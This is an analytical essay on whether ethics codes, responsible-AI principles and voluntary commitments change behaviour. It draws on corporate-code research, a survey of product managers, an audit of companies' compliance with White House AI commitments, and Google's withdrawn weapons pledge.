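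Cowgill and Dell'Acqua named prediction accuracy as the main outcome in the trial's public registration, *Biased Programmers?* (2019), which makes it less likely that they chose accuracy afterwards because it gave a good result. They planned for 464 programmers, including 200 hired developers, but the trial had fewer experienced engineers than they intended. They also predicted that some programmers would misunderstand or ignore the technical guidance.

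This trial is about AI and measures real work, so it is closer to the question than the ACM experiment, but it doesn't show that a code of ethics would have worked. The reminder named a problem in the task the engineers were doing, whereas a code covers a whole profession. Following the reminder was also in the engineers' interest. Students were graded, and freelancers competed for bonuses, on how accurately their algorithms predicted scores in a representative population, so correcting for flawed data could improve their grades or their chances of a bonus. Neither experiment tested a situation where the ethical choice went against the participants' interests, which is when codes matter most.

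A few paragraphs of ethical argument can also change whether people use AI at all, but not always for the better. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020) randomly exposed business decision-makers to campaigners' arguments about AI fairness. Arguments that algorithmic bias is inescapable led managers to abandon AI in favour of human review, even when the AI reduced gender and racial disparities. Arguments that compared AI with the status quo had the opposite effect.

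As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the ACM experiment, or a randomised trial that gives AI developers ethics principles and then measures the systems they build.

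## Do organisations act on the principles they publish?

The ACM experiment tested the effect of reading a code of ethics. A company can also train staff on its code, discipline people who break it and tie bonuses to it. Researchers have studied these measures for decades, mostly at companies unrelated to AI.

### Evidence from corporate codes

*The Effectiveness of Business Codes* (Kaptein and Schwartz, 2008) reviewed 79 empirical studies of company codes. Of these, 35% found codes effective, 16% found a weak positive link, 33% found no significant link and 14% had mixed results. One study found that a code could make things worse.

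The studies measured different things, from fraud and child labour to corporate reputation, and 61% of them relied on people's perceptions. Bowman (1981), for example, approached 650 companies, asked one person at each whether the company's code helped to ensure sound conduct, and got favourable answers. Kaptein and Schwartz found that questionnaires generally gave more favourable results than other methods, and they don't accept such self-assessments as adequate evidence. Kaptein was a director at KPMG Integrity, where he had helped more than 40 companies develop codes, so he had little professional reason to criticise favourable surveys.

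Only four of the 79 studies used fairly objective data on conduct or its results. Mathews (1987) looked at civil actions that four US federal agencies brought against 485 manufacturers between 1973 and 1980, and found that codes made a slight but statistically insignificant difference. But a company that expects legal trouble has more reason to adopt a code, which could hide a real benefit. Kaptein and Wempe (1998) found that damage to company vehicles at Schiphol Airport in Amsterdam had fallen by 25% six months after the introduction of a code. A before-and-after comparison at one airport can't show how much of the fall the code caused.

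One experiment in the review tested whether a code could counter pressure from a manager, which the ACM experiment did not. Ford and colleagues (1982) asked people to imagine that their boss had made a large error in a report that made a break-even project look very profitable. The boss wanted them to sign the report and destroy the correct figures. One group learned that the company's code didn't cover such cases, and the other that it gave amnesty to any employee who told the boss's superior the truth. The two groups' decisions differed by only 3%. Kaptein and Schwartz object that this only shows that managers have more influence than codes. They are partly right, but both groups faced the same boss, so the small difference also suggests that the amnesty didn't help much.

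The evidence is more consistent when researchers distinguish having a code from supporting it with measures such as training or sanctions. The review's one negative result came from the Ethics Resource Center (1994), an American non-profit. It found that employees had a worse view of ethical behaviour in their workplace when a code had no other support, and a better view when the company also had ethics training and an ethics office. Laczniak and Inderrieden (1987) gave students a simulated office in-tray and found that codes had an impact only with sanctions attached. The meta-analysis that Mittelstadt cites supports the same conclusion. But some pooled research on corporate crime finds a positive effect for codes as well as for enforcement and support from senior managers, so we can't conclude that a code alone never works.

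*Toward Effective Codes* (Kaptein, 2011) tested whether unethical behaviour was related to a code's content, how often and how well the company communicated it, and whether senior and local managers made it part of the organisation. A model that included all of these explained 32% of the differences in observed unethical behaviour, while the existence of a code explained very little. The 32% doesn't mean that a well-supported code cuts misconduct by that amount. Kaptein also found conditions in which codes backfired.

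Some of the best evidence on conduct comes from factories that supply Western brands, because researchers can ask the workers. In 2004 Egels-Zandén interviewed 108 employees outside Chinese toy factories, without warning the factories' managers. The suppliers were not complying with their customers' codes and were deceiving the inspectors, so the codes alone were clearly not enough. Four of the factories still existed about five years later, and interviews with more than 100 workers showed that conditions had improved substantially. Egels-Zandén attributes this mainly to closer monitoring and more outside pressure, but China also introduced a stronger labour contract law in 2008, which may explain part of the improvement.

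How much a company must give up to comply also seems to matter. Bartley and Egels-Zandén (2015) interviewed union officials at 192 factories in Indonesia and found that codes improved health and safety but did not affect union rights. Unlike safety equipment, stronger unions would have challenged managers' control. This fits Munn's complaint that AI principles rarely conflict with business interests.

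### Principles in product teams

Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, asked similar questions about generative AI. They interviewed 25 product managers in the United States, most of them in the technology industry, and surveyed 303 people who work in product management in several countries. Mittelstadt is a co-author, and Google funded the research.

About 80% of the survey respondents said they had adopted at least one responsible AI practice. The most common was considering and protecting data privacy (47%), followed by training in responsible AI (43%). Only 25% had audited generative AI tools, and 14% had done adversarial testing, in which people try to make a system misbehave. These practices take very different amounts of work, and Smith and colleagues note that considering privacy can be as simple as reading a model's terms of service.

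They then compared these answers with what respondents reported about their employers, controlling for company size and industry. People whose employers had responsible AI principles had higher odds of adopting each of the eight practices, with odds ratios ranging from 1.83 for data privacy to 7.06 for training.

An odds ratio of 7.06 means that the odds are about seven times as high, which is different from being seven times as likely. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose 25% of people at companies without principles take the training. Their odds are 25 to 75, or one third. Multiplying that by 7.06 gives odds of about 2.35, or a chance of 2.35 ÷ 3.35, which is about 70%. People at companies with principles would then be 2.8 times as likely to take the training. The odds ratio is closer to the ratio of the chances when a practice is rare.

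In their abstract, Smith and colleagues credit leadership commitment and principles with making some practices "up to fourteen times more likely". That figure comes from an odds ratio of 14.44 for adversarial testing at companies with a policy on generative AI, which is more concrete than a set of principles. The odds ratio also overstates the change in likelihood. If 5% of people at companies without a policy did such testing, the ratio would imply about 43% at companies with one, or nearly nine times the share.

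Even 2.8 times as many would be a large difference, but the survey can't show that principles caused it. The same people reported both the principles and the practices, at the same time. Someone who took the training may have learned there that the company had principles, while a colleague who skipped it never found out. People who care about ethics are also more likely to remember both. And a company worried about regulators may publish principles and buy training at the same time, when it might have bought the training even without the principles. Smith and colleagues similarly suggest that companies may roll out both as a single strategy, but say their data can't confirm it.

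The interviews help explain how principles might work. Aditya (all the names are pseudonyms) said principles from leadership become a mandate for the people building products. A product manager who wants to delay a launch can then cite principles the company has already endorsed. But Jae said promotions were closely tied to shipping products, and Jill saw a "void" between what companies write and what they do. Peter assumed other teams had already checked that the tools he used were responsible.

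Other employees often think product managers decide whether ethical concerns delay a product, but the product managers mostly saw themselves as upholding standards that senior managers had set. So a principle is less likely to change much if senior managers don't act on it. In the survey, clear incentives were also associated with higher odds of six practices, including audits and bias testing, but had no significant link to privacy or transparency work, which people can do without much help from their employer.

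### Promises to the White House

A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise to take specific actions, with no legal penalty for breaking it. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight such commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked what all 16 had done.

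They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the original wording. One indicator, for example, is whether a company includes AI systems in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, using only information the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

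The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run a copy. The average there was 17% according to the abstract but 23% according to the results section. Palantir accounts for the whole difference, scoring 0% in one version and 100% in the other. In both versions, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero.

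A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that they found a broken promise. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything about their actions. A company might also have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published enough to earn two of the three points for protecting model weights, so secrecy probably doesn't excuse all the zeros.

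Conversely, high scores show compliance but may not show an effect. The highest average, 92%, was for watermarking and other ways of tracing AI-generated audio and images. But only eight of the 16 companies made models that produce audio or images, and many of the others got full marks because they had nothing to watermark. Every company also earned the point for reporting what its models can do, which companies already have good reason to advertise.

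Companies could also get credit for things they did before they signed. Wang and colleagues supplemented their manual search with an AI search tool, which they asked what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, but the first companies didn't sign until that July. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that joined in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better, in which case the companies that scored well may have had to change least.

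These commitments are also a poor guide to how companies treat broad principles. A promise to set up a bug bounty specifies an action that outsiders can look for, which broad principles rarely do. Some of the commitments were just as vague as broad principles, which made them awkward to score. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. If the evidence of compliance is this uneven for specific promises to a government, there is little reason to expect better from general statements of values.

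### Google and the weapons pledge

Google's record on military work is useful evidence because the company made a fairly specific pledge, faced a decision covered by it, and later withdrew the pledge. In 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to leave the project and promise never to build technology for warfare. About a dozen employees resigned. On 1 June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019.

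Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, published the company's AI principles on 7 June, six days later. The published principles therefore can't have caused the withdrawal, although managers were probably drafting them at the time. Protest and the fear of losing staff and reputation are a much better explanation. Leaving also cost Google little in the short term. Google executives reportedly told employees that the contract was worth about $9 million, and Google's parent company had revenue of about $137 billion that year. However, leaked emails suggested that the executives expected the work to grow.

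The principles listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Pichai added that Google would keep working with governments and the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and search and rescue.

The best evidence that the principles had an effect came that October, when Google decided not to bid for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its AI principles, and that it lacked government certifications for parts of the contract. The principles made no difference if the missing certifications would have kept Google out anyway, but they may have mattered if it could have worked around the problem, perhaps by bidding with a partner. Outsiders can't tell which is true, but Google did at least cite its principles as a reason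 for giving up possible revenue.

The pressure behind the pledge later weakened. In December 2022 Google won a share of JEDI's replacement, a contract worth up to $9 billion across four companies. Selling general cloud computing doesn't necessarily break a promise about weapons, so the contract doesn't prove that Google broke its pledge. Protesters had won in 2018, but in April 2024 Google fired dozens of employees after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government.

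On 4 February 2025 Google revised its AI principles and removed the list of applications it would not pursue. In a blog post explaining the change, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead its development. In the revised principles, Google promises human oversight and alignment with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but no longer rules out weapons. That July the Pentagon awarded Google a contract worth up to $200 million for AI work, and gave similar contracts to Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

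Google's removal of its pledge is good evidence that the pledge was unenforced, and weak evidence that it had some effect while it lasted. Google wrote the pledge and could delete it with no regulator or court to object, so critics can fairly say that it lasted only until it became inconvenient. But the deletion was certain to attract bad publicity, and Google would have had little reason to accept that if the pledge had no effect at all. It presumably expected the old wording to get in the way of some work, or at least to make that work embarrassing. It may also have wanted to signal to the government that it was willing to take on its work.

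### The 2026 accord

On 29 September 2026 several AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general). Its first deadline is approaching. According to a Reuters report, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), the White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

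Outsiders should be able to check whether each company has named an auditor, if the companies disclose it. The promise to form a safety team is harder to assess, because several of these companies have employed safety researchers for years and could keep the promise by renaming a department. Five of the six also signed the 2023 commitments, which included a promise to empower "trust and safety" teams. Wang and colleagues found adequate public evidence of that at only one of the five, Google.

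The deadlines are also in an odd order. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors are supposed to be in place, so a company could meet the December deadline before anyone has settled what its auditor should check.
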